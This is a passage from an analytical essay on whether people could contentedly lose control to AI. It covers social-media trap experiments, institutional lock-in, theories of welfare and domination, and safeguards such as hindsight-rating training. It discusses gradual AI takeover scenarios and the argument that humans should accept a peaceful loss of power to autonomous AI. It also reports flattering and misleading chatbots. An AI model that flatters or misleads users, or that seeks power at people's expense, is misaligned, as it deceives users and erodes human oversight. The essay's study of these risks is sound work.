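They and the economist Leonardo Bursztyn looked for such traps among more than 1,000 American college students. In the experiment, which Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) describe in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students who used TikTok or Instagram answered three questions:

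- How much money would you want for deactivating your account for four weeks while everyone else keeps theirs?
- How much would you want if the other students taking part at your university were also deactivating theirs for money?
- Would you pay to have all these accounts deactivated, including your own, or would you want money for it?

The answers could lead to real payments, so students had a reason to be truthful. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation at any university where they could recruit two thirds of the students.

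The average TikTok user valued four weeks of access at $55 if others kept using it and at $39 if fewer students on campus did, according to Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*. But the same users would pay an average of $24 to switch TikTok off for everyone on campus, including themselves.

These amounts are consistent if a campus without TikTok counts as zero. The average user is at −$24 when everyone has TikTok. If she alone left, she would lose another $55 and be at −$79.

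| | Other students have TikTok | Other students don't |
|---|---|---|
| She has TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
| She doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

She is better off with TikTok whatever the others do. But if everyone keeps it, they each end up at −$24 instead of zero. A promise to leave together wouldn't hold, because each student could gain $39 by going back. The table is a simplification, since it combines averages and the mass deactivation would not have covered every student.

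Instagram was less of a trap than TikTok. In the 2023 draft, Instagram users wanted $47 to quit on their own but would pay $10 for everyone to quit. The draft estimates that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. When asked why they stayed, they most often cited the fear of missing out.

When asked the same questions about map apps, students wanted to keep them even if everyone would lose them together, which suggests that they weren't just confused by the questions or hostile to technology companies. On average, students gave the mass deactivation of Instagram a 45% chance of happening, but those who thought it more likely were keener to get rid of the platform. The result may not apply to older people, whose social lives depend less on a single campus.

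These students were not contented, and a politician who looked only at how much they used TikTok would misjudge what they wanted. So a society can get stuck with a service even if its users aren't happy. But trapped users have a reason to complain, and many would presumably welcome a rule that applied to everyone.

### Whether AI assistants are a trap

Ruth loses nothing by writing her own birthday notes, even if her neighbours have an assistant write theirs. For private tasks like this, an assistant is less like TikTok and more like a map app, which people find useful whether or not others have it.

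The comparison with TikTok is closer at work or university. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes "resistors", people who dislike a platform but join when they would lose too much socially by staying away. An AI assistant could put similar pressure on people by raising what others expect of them. If most of Ruth's colleagues use one to write twice as many reports, her manager may expect the same from her. Some computing students already say they can't keep up with their work without AI.

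AI companions could create a trap more slowly. If Maya starts spending her evenings with a chatbot, Ruth has one fewer friend to call, which makes a chatbot more attractive to Ruth too. Deactivation experiments would not detect this effect, because the participants' friends keep their usual habits.

The same three questions would show whether a trap exists. Researchers could ask students how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a term while their classmates kept using it, and then whether they would pay to have everyone in the course, themselves included, give it up. The payments would have to be real, unlike those in the Bogotá survey, which also asked people only about giving up AI on their own.

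### How a handover becomes hard to reverse

Economists and historians call an arrangement "locked in" when people can no longer easily abandon it, even if they would now choose something else. Suppose the council that arranges home care for Ruth's father starts using AI to decide how many hours of help each person gets. At first, caseworkers check every decision. They seldom disagree with the AI, so the council doesn't replace caseworkers who retire. Because the AI can take hundreds of details into account, the rules grow until nobody could apply them by hand. Families are pleased because they get an answer in a day instead of six weeks.

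Ten years later, a newly elected council wants to change how it allocates care and put people back in charge. It would have to hire and train caseworkers, rewrite the rules and accept long delays. It would also need to explain to satisfied families why their service would get worse. The council still has the legal power to change course, but it lacks the staff, a system people can run and any public demand for change.

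*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this happening to a whole economy. AI systems start with emails and office tasks and go on to run departments and supply chains. Each improvement makes business faster and more complicated, so firms need more AI to keep up. Eventually, people lose the skills to take over again, and they would lose their livelihoods if the systems were switched off. The paper compares these systems to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense harm.

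The comparison also shows a gap in the argument, because people can depend on a system without losing control of it. They depend completely on electricity, but governments still decide how to generate it and who may sell it. The public loses control when nobody who answers to it understands the system well enough to direct it, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure how close any institution is to that point.

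Lock-in does not have to be permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that American railways once used more than twenty incompatible track widths. Each company had reason to keep its own, but after the Civil War they were replaced by a single standard. This is only partly reassuring, because it took a war to speed up the change. The railways also had engineers who knew how to lay track, whereas the council in the example no longer has caseworkers.

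### Whether competition forces leaders to give up big decisions

Drexler expects leaders to keep making the most important decisions themselves. He accepts that competition will push people to let AI act alone where speed is critical, as in guiding missiles or trading shares. But strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can instead suggest several excellent options. A leader who picks one of them gets nearly all the benefit of the AI's ability without giving up control.

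Senior people could keep control of decisions even when events move fast. The United States, for example, has spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that allows for an immediate counterstrike. In an emergency, a leader could glance at a list of good options and choose by instinct. Drexler argues that as AI takes over higher-level decisions, each further handover brings more risk and less benefit. He therefore expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

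Zvi takes the opposite view, that anyone who insists on staying involved will lose to a rival who leaves the decisions to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect competition to make replacing human managers seem inevitable. Which side is right depends on how much a company loses by waiting for a human to decide. A company that sets its strategy once a year loses little by taking a week to think, but the same week would be ruinous if AI made markets change so fast that the company needed a new strategy every day. None of these writers measures how fast strategic decisions would have to become.

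Drexler's argument is a good reply to the claim that competition leaves leaders no choice, but a weaker one to contented disempowerment, where people hand over decisions because it is easy and goes well. A minister who always approves the first option on a list keeps her formal authority, but after ten years she may be unable to tell whether the list left out something better. The leaders Drexler describes could also keep all their power while ordinary citizens lose theirs.

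### Whether people would resist

A common reply to such scenarios is that people push back when services fail them. Customers leave, journalists investigate, and voters remove governments. Within days of releasing a version of ChatGPT that flattered people too blatantly, OpenAI began withdrawing it.

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, uses this to criticise gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and Krook. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse, as though society would not organise to prevent disaster. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for limits on AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

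He also expects AI to divide people. Some will become attached to AI systems and defend them. Others will experience what psychologists call reactance, an urge to win back a freedom they feel they are losing. Countries will differ too, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. This makes a single worldwide loss of control less likely. Even the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke enough conflict or regulation to change how companies develop it.

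The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. They say that the more a restriction costs, the more reason firms have to evade it, and that countries that hold back may fall behind others. They give much less attention to strikes, political parties or protest movements that might succeed.

However, Jedlička's examples mostly involve people with an obvious grievance, such as losing their work. Ruth has no comparable reason to organise, and in his terms she is more likely to become attached to her assistant than to rebel against it. The machine-breakers' direct impact was also often short-lived. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

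His criticism does reveal a tension in contented disempowerment. Institutions stop needing people mainly when AI takes their jobs, but losing a job is one of the surest ways to become discontented. The scenario requires people to lose their economic importance while keeping an income and a life they like. Generous state payments might achieve that, but a government would have to introduce them before people grew angry, and keep paying after it no longer needed the recipients.

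The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Zvi, asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Cowen expects competing AI systems to continue to keep one another in check, because Chinese and American systems, for example, are unlikely to band together against humanity. Zvi answers that Kulveit's argument doesn't depend on AI systems banding together. People have been able to replace institutions that failed them badly because the institutions needed their cooperation. If that need disappears, AI systems could keep competing without anyone competing to serve people.

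Zvi's answer addresses Cowen's point about collusion but only partly answers the ordinary reply, because complaints and strikes can work as long as institutions need people. Contentment would therefore have to last for as long as people could still reverse the handover.

### How capable the AI would have to be

Bales argues that radical disempowerment by AI takeover depends on AI systems having broad goals, as well as on extreme AI power, which he considers speculative. A system with a narrow goal, such as advising on one share trade within a minute, has little reason to control a country. A system with a broad goal, such as making as much money as possible with no limit on time or method, might want every resource it could get.

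His argument doesn't transfer directly to contented disempowerment, which can happen without anyone seizing control. Ruth's assistant and her father's care system could both have narrow goals and do exactly what their owners asked. Bales notes that many such systems might together take away people's influence even if no system aims to, but says modelling this would need its own paper.

Even so, the gradual route leads to the most extreme outcomes Kulveit describes only if AI replaces people in nearly all the work that matters, including policing and defence. People keep some bargaining power as long as institutions need a substantial part of their work. If AI could do half of all jobs, the people in the other half could still go on strike. Smaller losses, such as a company gaining influence over Ruth or a council losing the ability to assess care, could happen with AI only modestly better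 than today's.

### Links with evidence and links without

The evidence is strongest for individual users and gets weaker at each step towards a society that cannot change course.

| Link | What supports it | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on AI services that they like | Experiments and records of real conversations | Good for some users, mostly over weeks or months |
| People stay with a product that they wish nobody had | The TikTok and Instagram experiment | Good for social media among students; untested there for AI assistants |
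| Organisations hand work to AI | The trial among Alibaba's customer-service workers | Limited to routine tasks at one company; nothing on decisions about what to pursue |
| Institutions neglect people they no longer need | Comparison with oil-rich states | Suggestive, with exceptions |
| Losses in one area speed up losses in others | Historical cases such as tobacco lobbying | Conjecture for AI |
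| A society cannot take back what it handed over | Comparisons with power grids and railways | Conjecture |
| Contented people let all this happen | Users' approval of single conversations | Conjecture for voters and citizens |

Some of the conjectures could become testable. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how complex new laws are, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. These measures could show influence moving away from people, but researchers would also have to ask people whether they had noticed and whether they minded.

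## Whether losing control is bad for people who are content

Suppose researchers did ask, and people said they had noticed and did not mind. Twenty years from now, Ruth's assistant handles her letters, her money and most of her plans, and similar systems run her council and much of her government. She knows what she can no longer do for herself and how she came to like the arrangement. She has tried a month without it and was glad to go back. By the criterion for considered interests, her reliance is consistent with her own interests. If something has still gone wrong, it is not that Ruth lacks what she would want on reflection.

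### Pleasure and the experience machine

Hedonists about welfare hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it. Their argument about Ruth is short:

1. Her life goes well or badly for her only according to how it feels to her.
2. It feels at least as good as a life in which she decided more for herself.
3. So she is no worse off.

The scenario assumes that relying on AI feels as good as the alternative, though the trial in which people felt less lonely after two weeks without AI gives some reason to doubt this. Under that assumption, anyone who thinks Ruth's life goes worse has to accept that something other than feelings matters.

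The best-known argument that people's wellbeing depends on more than how their lives feel comes from Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagines a machine that gives people any experience they want, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They don't know that the experiences aren't real. He expected most people to refuse to enter the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation. Most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them, whatever it feels like.

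Some philosophers think there is a better explanation. Perhaps people refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Several studies have tested this:

- Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's question to 79 students. He asked others to choose for a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and enjoyed that half far more.
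- Felipe De Brigard's 2010 study, which The Chronicle of Higher Education described, reversed the question. Students imagined learning that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine, and chose whether to unplug.
- Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed Boris's case so that both lives would be equally happy.
- Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, had people choose for themselves between reality and a more enjoyable machine. In a second version, all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

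| Scenario | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life unknown | 54% |
| Already in a machine, real life in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Already in a machine, real life as a millionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 45% |
| Boris, with both lives equally happy | 90% |
| Own choice, with the machine far more enjoyable | 58% |
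| Own choice, after family and friends have gone into machines | 32% |

De Brigard's results suggest that the status quo matters, since half of his students turned down a millionaire's life to keep the one they knew. But it can't be the only factor, because 54% chose to leave the only life they had known for a reality they knew nothing about. The prison version had just 24 respondents, and wanting to avoid prison is enough to explain why most of them chose to stay in the machine, even without bias. Another philosopher, Basil Smith, argues that people who leave the machine would lose their friends and their home, and that wanting to keep those is rational.

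In the Boris study, the share choosing the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version. Weijers attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to having Boris spend half his life in the machine and half outside it. Only the last change directly addresses the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce its influence. He concludes that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

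Cosker-Rowland points out that someone could believe reality is good for people and still send Boris into the machine because it offers so much more pleasure. When the two lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 participants (90%) chose reality. They had no option to say that the lives were equally good, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a better objection. Even someone who is almost sure that hedonism is true should pick reality when both lives are equally pleasant, in case hedonism is false. So the result shows that most people give reality some weight, but they might give it very little.

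Much of that weight seems to come from other people. Refusals fell from 58% to 32% once family and friends had gone.

Status quo bias can also distort judgements about Ruth's life. People today may recoil from it because it is unlike their own, and Ruth may approve of it because she is used to it. Both reactions are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds the case of virtual worlds such as Second Life, whose users find meaning in simulated experiences.

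Unlike a person in the tank, Ruth has a real sister and knows who writes her letters. The closest parallel to her case is Nozick's suggestion, which Weijers (2013) discusses in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, that people want to live their own lives instead of having a machine live them. None of these studies separates that wish from the wish for contact with reality. A study could do so by asking people to compare two real and equally happy lives, only one of which the person runs herself.

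A variant by the philosopher Shelly Kagan is closer to what AI might do. A businessman is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all deceiving him for their own gain. His life feels exactly as it would if their love and respect were real, yet most people think it goes worse. Suppose Ruth's sister also has an assistant, and the two assistants settle the sisters' quarrel while each sister believes the other chose her own words. A hedonist has to say that this is as good for the sisters as a real reconciliation, provided they never find out.

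### Desires created in order to be satisfied

Someone who rejects hedonism might say that a life goes well when a person gets what she wants. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, tests this view with an imaginary drug. If you let him inject you with it, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, but going without it for more than an hour would be very painful. He promises you all the doses you will need for the rest of your life.

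On what Parfit calls a summative theory, every satisfied desire adds to your welfare in proportion to its strength. The injection would then benefit you, because it would create thousands of strong desires that would all be satisfied. Parfit finds this implausible. He considers ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But people in great pain would prefer not to have the desire for it to stop, so the revised theory would imply that the pain can't be bad for them. He prefers a global theory, which counts only preferences about your life as a whole or a large part of it. On this theory, the injection is bad for you because you would prefer not to become addicted and would regret it afterwards.

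The global theory gives the right answer because Parfit's addict regrets the addiction. Ruth, like Frankfurt's willing addict, regrets nothing. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a case closer to hers, a pill that would make a happy person give up her goals, career and the people she loves, but leave her with higher well-being than before. The essay argues that taking the pill could still be worse for someone who would rather honour the attachments she has now. That argument applies to Ruth as she was at the start, but it doesn't explain why her earlier wants should outrank her later ones.

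Parfit has a partial answer. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, when he would be glad of either choice afterwards. Being glad of the evening he chose can't show that it was the better one, so he compares how glad he would have been in each case. If Ruth is mildly glad of her life with the assistant but would have been very glad of a life she ran herself, running her own life would have been better for her, even though she has no complaint about the one she has. But nobody can observe both lives, and the comparison would favour a service that made her passionately fond of it.

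The third kind of theory in Parfit's essay is an objective list, on which some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The theories disagree about Ruth:

| Theory of welfare | What it counts | Is contented Ruth worse off? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How her life feels | Not while the pleasure lasts |
| Summative desire theory | Every desire, by its strength | Probably better off, since the assistant creates wants and meets them |
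| Global desire theory | Her preferences about her life as a whole | Only if she would have been gladder of the other life |
| Objective list | Goods such as using her abilities, knowledge and liberty | Yes in some respects, though other goods may make up for it |

The objective-list argument holds that developing one's abilities and thinking for oneself are good for people even if they don't care about either. Ruth does less of both, so on this view she is worse off in that respect. Parfit supports such theories with John Rawls's case of a man who could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If his life seems to go badly even though it is exactly what he wants, then getting what one wants isn't enough for a good life.

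It is hard to decide what belongs on the list. Few people think it is bad for someone to be unable to navigate by the stars, so a defender of the list has to explain why deciding how to treat one's sister is different. A defender can reply that how Ruth treats her sister concerns who she is to the people around her. But Sugden would ask what entitles anyone to press the point on Ruth if she has heard it and disagrees.

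### Domination by a kind master

Republican political theorists look at who has power over Ruth rather than how well her life goes. Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the people subject to it have no control over it. He gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse still isn't free, because the rider could pull the reins at any moment.

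The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI in 2023. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, had said that if we are lucky, superintelligent machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow replied that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument in steps:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
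3. A superintelligent AI would be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, however friendly it was, and so would dominate them.
4. So they should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Nothing here depends on how people feel, so Ruth's contentment is no answer to it. But her situation differs from the one Sparrow describes.

Unlike the horse, which can't get rid of its rider, Ruth can leave. In her first year with the assistant, the company could give her bad advice but could hardly stop her from writing her own letter or trying a competitor. After twenty years, refusing the assistant's help would be much harder. Luck notes that on Pettit's account domination comes in degrees, so the company's power over Ruth can grow with her dependence even if it never treats her any differently.

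People can also have control over a service they can't leave. Ruth's father can't opt out of the council's care system, but he and other voters may be able to change its rules, and power that is reliably accountable to the people it affects is not arbitrary. Once the council can no longer run any other system, voting no longer gives them that control.

Who holds the power also matters. Sparrow has in mind an AI that nobody could overthrow. The company that makes Ruth's assistant can retrain it or switch it off, so it is the company that dominates her. This version of the argument is less dramatic, but it applies to AI far short of superintelligence. The problem is also easier to fix, since courts and parliaments know how to restrain companies. That knowledge would no longer help if the company came to depend on AI systems it could not direct.

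Building an AI that is incapable of acting against people's interests might meet the objection. Sparrow accepts that this would preserve freedom, but he doubts that anyone could do it to a superintelligence, or that something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Ruth's problem is more practical, because if the company can rewrite what it has hard-wired, she still depends on the company's goodwill.

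Luck also questions whether people should want an AI that can never act against their interests. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out alien civilisations to protect its luxury. An AI able to stop this would dominate people, but he thinks the future would be better with it. He compares such an AI to parents, whose power their children can't control, and to God. Anyone who hopes that a perfectly good God exists is hoping for a being that could interfere with everyone at will. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone interfering for the right reasons.

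Luck's example shows that the benefits of domination can outweigh its harm, but not that domination is harmless. It also concerns people about to commit an atrocity, while Ruth is only asking what to write to her sister. The comparison with parents doesn't fit her case well, because good parents give up their power as the child learns to manage without them, and Ruth is becoming less able to manage without the AI. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to trust with such power.

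A contented person is more likely to reject the claim that she should want to be free in Pettit's sense. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye as equals, without fear or flattery. Ruth isn't afraid of the company and never flatters it, so she seems to pass. Either the test fails for people who don't feel the power others have over them, or that power matters less when nobody feels it. Republicans can reply, in terms that would also appeal to a hedonist, that freedom matters as protection, because a company that can do as it likes may one day do something terrible.

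### Contentment that someone else can end

Suppose Ruth is a hedonist who cares nothing for freedom as such. She still has a reason to worry:

1. Her happiness depends on a provider continuing to treat her well.
2. In any year there is some chance that it will stop, because of a new owner, a bankruptcy, a price rise or a fault.
3. By then she may be unable to manage without it or to make the provider change course.
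4. So her dependence has a cost now, even if every day so far has been happy.

The drug in Parfit's example seems harmless partly because he promises the supplies will never run out. Without that promise, even a hedonist would refuse the injection.

In an example with invented numbers, Ruth has 40 years left to live. A year of managing her own affairs gives her 7 units of happiness, a year with a good assistant gives her 8, and a year with a bad one that she can't do without gives her 3. If she uses the assistant, it has a 2% chance each year, starting with the first, of turning bad permanently. On average, she can expect about 27.2 good years and 12.8 bad ones.

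| | Expected happiness over 40 years |
|---|---|
| She never relies on an assistant | 40 × 7 = 280 |
| She relies on one but can go back to managing alone | 27.2 × 8 + 12.8 × 7 ≈ 307 |
| She relies on one and can't go back | 27.2 × 8 + 12.8 × 3 ≈ 256 |

The service in the last two rows is the same, and it feels the same until it changes, but using it is worthwhile only for people who can leave. With these numbers, people who can't leave would benefit overall from depending on it only if the yearly risk were below about 1.1%.

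That risk is real. OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering without giving users a say, and it quickly reversed the change partly because many people noticed and objected.

A defender of reliance can fairly answer that managing alone is risky too. People make disastrous decisions without AI, and a good assistant might prevent more harm than its failure would cause. The value of 7 should allow for that, and a hedonist who thinks the true figure is 5 would take the assistant even without a way back. But the answer is less convincing for a whole society. Maya can help Ruth with her letters if only Ruth's assistant fails, but if everyone's fails in the same week, nobody will have kept up the practice needed to help. People born later would also inherit the dependence without having chosen it.

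The argument from fragility would fail if the risk were zero, since dependence would then be worth 320. Sparrow's objection would still apply, but it requires the premise that freedom matters to people who don't miss it. The objections based on Nozick's machine and on a list of goods require rejecting hedonism. The argument from fragility requires no particular theory of welfare, only the claims that future misery is bad and that Ruth has become less able to avoid it.

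### The case for accepting a peaceful loss of power

In Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a writer predicts that most people will accept "any arrangement which gives them better food and clothing at a cheaper rate", even if it makes machines their masters. Some people now argue that accepting such an arrangement could be right.

Matthew Barnett, a founder of the automation company Mechanize, made this argument in the online discussion of the gradual disempowerment paper by Kulveit and colleagues. A comment under the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* presents the same case. It runs roughly as follows:

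1. A group can lose relative power without its members living worse. Europe's aristocrats lost their dominance in the Industrial Revolution, but many of them grew richer from it.
2. Other people's lives count too, and industry made most of them much better off.
3. Sophisticated AI systems may also have interests that count, and it would be wrong to dismiss those interests because the systems are not biological.
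4. So a peaceful and gradual loss of human power need not be bad, and might be good.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* bases the case mainly on the third claim. It compares AI systems with human children, whom people are happy to see grow up and shape the future.

The essay uses the aristocracy as a warning, because aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics but still lost their power within one or two centuries. Its readers disagree about how the aristocrats fared. One notes that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, while others point to the French royal family, the Qing dynasty and the millions of lesser nobles whose families no longer live off land. Another reader asks for a breakdown of what happened to all of them, but nobody provides one. The aristocrats who lost their property or lives did so after losing the power to prevent it,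 as the argument from fragility would predict.

Aristocrats also lost a different kind of power than Ruth did. Bales distinguishes power over others from power to do things. Landowners who could no longer command their tenants could still run their own lives, and some went into industry. Ruth, who never had power over anyone, has lost the ability to do things for herself, and nobody gains from her loss the way tenants gained from their landlords' decline.

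The claim about AI interests may not apply to her either. If her assistant has no experiences, control has passed from Ruth to a company, and the only others who benefit are its owners and perhaps its other customers. If AI systems have interests, the argument is much stronger and no longer depends on whether contented people are worse off. But it would support giving those systems a fair share of influence, which does not require people to lose theirs.

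One reader replied to the comment by asking whether it amounts to "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". People who adjust their values to favour the winner will approve of any outcome. The same reader doubts that whoever wins will care about people in return. Barnett expects the law to protect people, as it now protects pensioners who live on their savings. But pensioners can vote, and they live among people who expect to grow old too. A peaceful transition would need someone able to enforce its terms on the more powerful side, so even people who welcome it have a reason to keep enough power to object.

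## Safeguards that leave the choice with the user

People can keep some of that power by deciding in advance what to hand over and when. Companies can also train assistants differently, and governments can restrict how companies design them, but then someone other than the user has to judge what is good for her.

### Limits that hold at the moment of temptation

A limit works only if it still applies when the user wants to break it. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth thinks on Sunday that letting the assistant answer her sister on Wednesday would be worth −2 to her. On Wednesday, temptation adds 5, so it seems worth 3. If she can dismiss a reminder of her plan with one tap, she lets the assistant answer. If getting round the limit takes effort that she counts as −5, she doesn't. On the night her father goes into hospital, the assistant's help is worth 8 by her Sunday standard and seems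 worth 13, so she makes the effort and is still 3 better off by her Sunday standard. If she couldn't override the limit, she would go without help worth 8.

A good limit is harder to override when the temptation is stronger. The phone limits that cut people's screen time took a day to change, and by then the evening's temptation had passed. The European Commission reasoned similarly in February 2026, when it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law. It thought the app's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss to give users much control.

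Some urges may pass after a short delay. The urge to watch the next drama episode lasted about seven minutes on average, so a viewer who had to wait twenty might no longer want to watch it. But Ruth's wish to avoid a difficult letter may not fade, because the letter is just as difficult twenty minutes later.

AI companies' own safeguards are easy to override. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced pop-up messages that suggest a break during long sessions, with a "Keep chatting" button. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a page where people can review up to a year of their use, set quiet hours and schedule break reminders, all of which they can dismiss. Neither announcement includes data on whether the reminders change what people do.

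Anthropic's page also includes questions such as "What's one thing you want to keep doing yourself?" This might help Ruth notice that she is losing practice at writing, which a timer can't do. But Anthropic creates the review only when a user opens the page, so it mostly reaches people who already wonder about their use. The review also poses a privacy risk, since Anthropic acknowledges that even high-level summaries can reveal sensitive personal patterns, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026).

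An assistant could offer a more precise limit than quiet hours, because it can distinguish a letter to Ruth's sister from a complaint to her landlord. She could tell it to ask her questions when she writes to her sister, instead of writing the letter for her, and to wait a day before accepting any change to this instruction.

### Conversations that help people cut down

A commitment device doesn't help people who never ask for one. *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI could make people want to change. The 2,719 British and American participants spent an average of three hours a day on social media. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four AI interviewers. The first asked neutral questions about how people spent their time. The second drew out people's own reasons for cutting down,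 the third discussed the pros and cons evenly, and the fourth told people to cut down and suggested how.

The table compares these three with the neutral interviewer. Motivation is in standard deviations.

| | Drew out reasons to cut down | Discussed pros and cons | Told people to cut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation straight afterwards | +0.52 | +0.21 | +0.43 |
| Motivation two weeks later | +0.15 | +0.07, possibly chance | +0.16 |
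| Cut in daily use that people predicted | 25 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Cut in daily use that people later reported | 11–12 minutes, possibly chance | 11–12 minutes, possibly chance | 24 minutes |

Drawing out people's own reasons also raised the amount they would pay for an app blocker from $3.00 to $3.82. The payments involved real money, so politeness towards the researchers alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Participants reported the cuts in use themselves, but their reports correlated strongly with screenshots that some of them uploaded.

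This is good evidence that AI can support self-control as well as weaken it. But the two most persuasive interviewers were the least neutral. The one that drew out people's reasons had instructions to steer them away from arguments for carrying on as before. The even-handed interviewer came closest to helping people work out what they would want on reflection, but had the smallest effect on their motivation. Some of the people the other interviewers persuaded may have been right to enjoy social media as much as they did. A company would also have little reason to offer such a conversation about its own product.

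### Training on later judgements

Limits don't change the service itself. To make an assistant less flattering, a company has to change what it rewards in training, because rewarding signs of user approval encourages flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used "Love" reactions to replies from Meta's chatbot to train a model, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

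Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting ratings after people learn how things turned out. Suppose a shopping chatbot falsely tells a customer that a television has the resolution she needs. She gives it a high rating, buys the television and is disappointed. The two kinds of rating measure different things:

immediate rating = the benefit she expects, given what the chatbot has led her to believe

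hindsight rating = the benefit she gets, given what she has actually bought

Because waiting for real outcomes is slow, the researchers used another AI model to simulate them. The chatbot can't improve the simulated television by raising a customer's hopes, so it gains less from misleading her. AI models also played the customers during training.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with a chatbot trained on one kind of rating or the other:

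| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. But the researchers had told customers exactly what to look for, and the truth became clear within minutes. Ruth's loss of practice at writing takes years to show, and there is no list of requirements for a good letter to her sister.

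Companies can shorten the wait by predicting long-term satisfaction from early signs and correcting the prediction as more evidence arrives. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) tested this method on a recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The method worked better than relying on short-term measures or waiting weeks for the full result.

Later ratings also have a drawback, because the service may have shaped the preferences behind them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by whether a person still supports what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end. If a company waits longer to ask for a rating, the user can consider more of the consequences, but the service has also had more time to change her. The paper acknowledges that deciding how to measure endorsement involves value judgements.

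People can also misjudge their own reasons. Participants in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI help, but it had almost no relation to what they chose. The effort a task required predicted their choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6. Ruth might sincerely say she was in a hurry when she mainly wanted to avoid writing a difficult letter. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people about an interaction both while it is happening and after they have seen the consequences. Comparing the answers could show where their judgement had changed, though not which answer was right.

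A system can also generate several replies and choose the one that best supports the user's autonomy without encouraging dependence. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) tried this, but its human evidence comes from one person, who preferred the chosen replies in 14 of 24 cases. Random choice would produce a result at least that favorable about a quarter of the time.

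### Measuring support for agency

A company that wants to reward support for users' agency first needs a way to recognise it. *HumanAgencyBench* gives a model 500 invented requests for each of six behaviours, including encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. Another AI model scores each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults. In the learning test, for example, a student asks for guidance on a statistics problem but not for the answer, and a reply that gives the answer loses seven points.

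The 25 models it tested, which are now old, averaged between 24% and 42% on the six behaviours. When users asked them to make a major decision, they typically expressed hesitation and then recommended an option. Newer models sometimes scored lower. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping appropriate social boundaries, such as declining to become a user's partner, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%.

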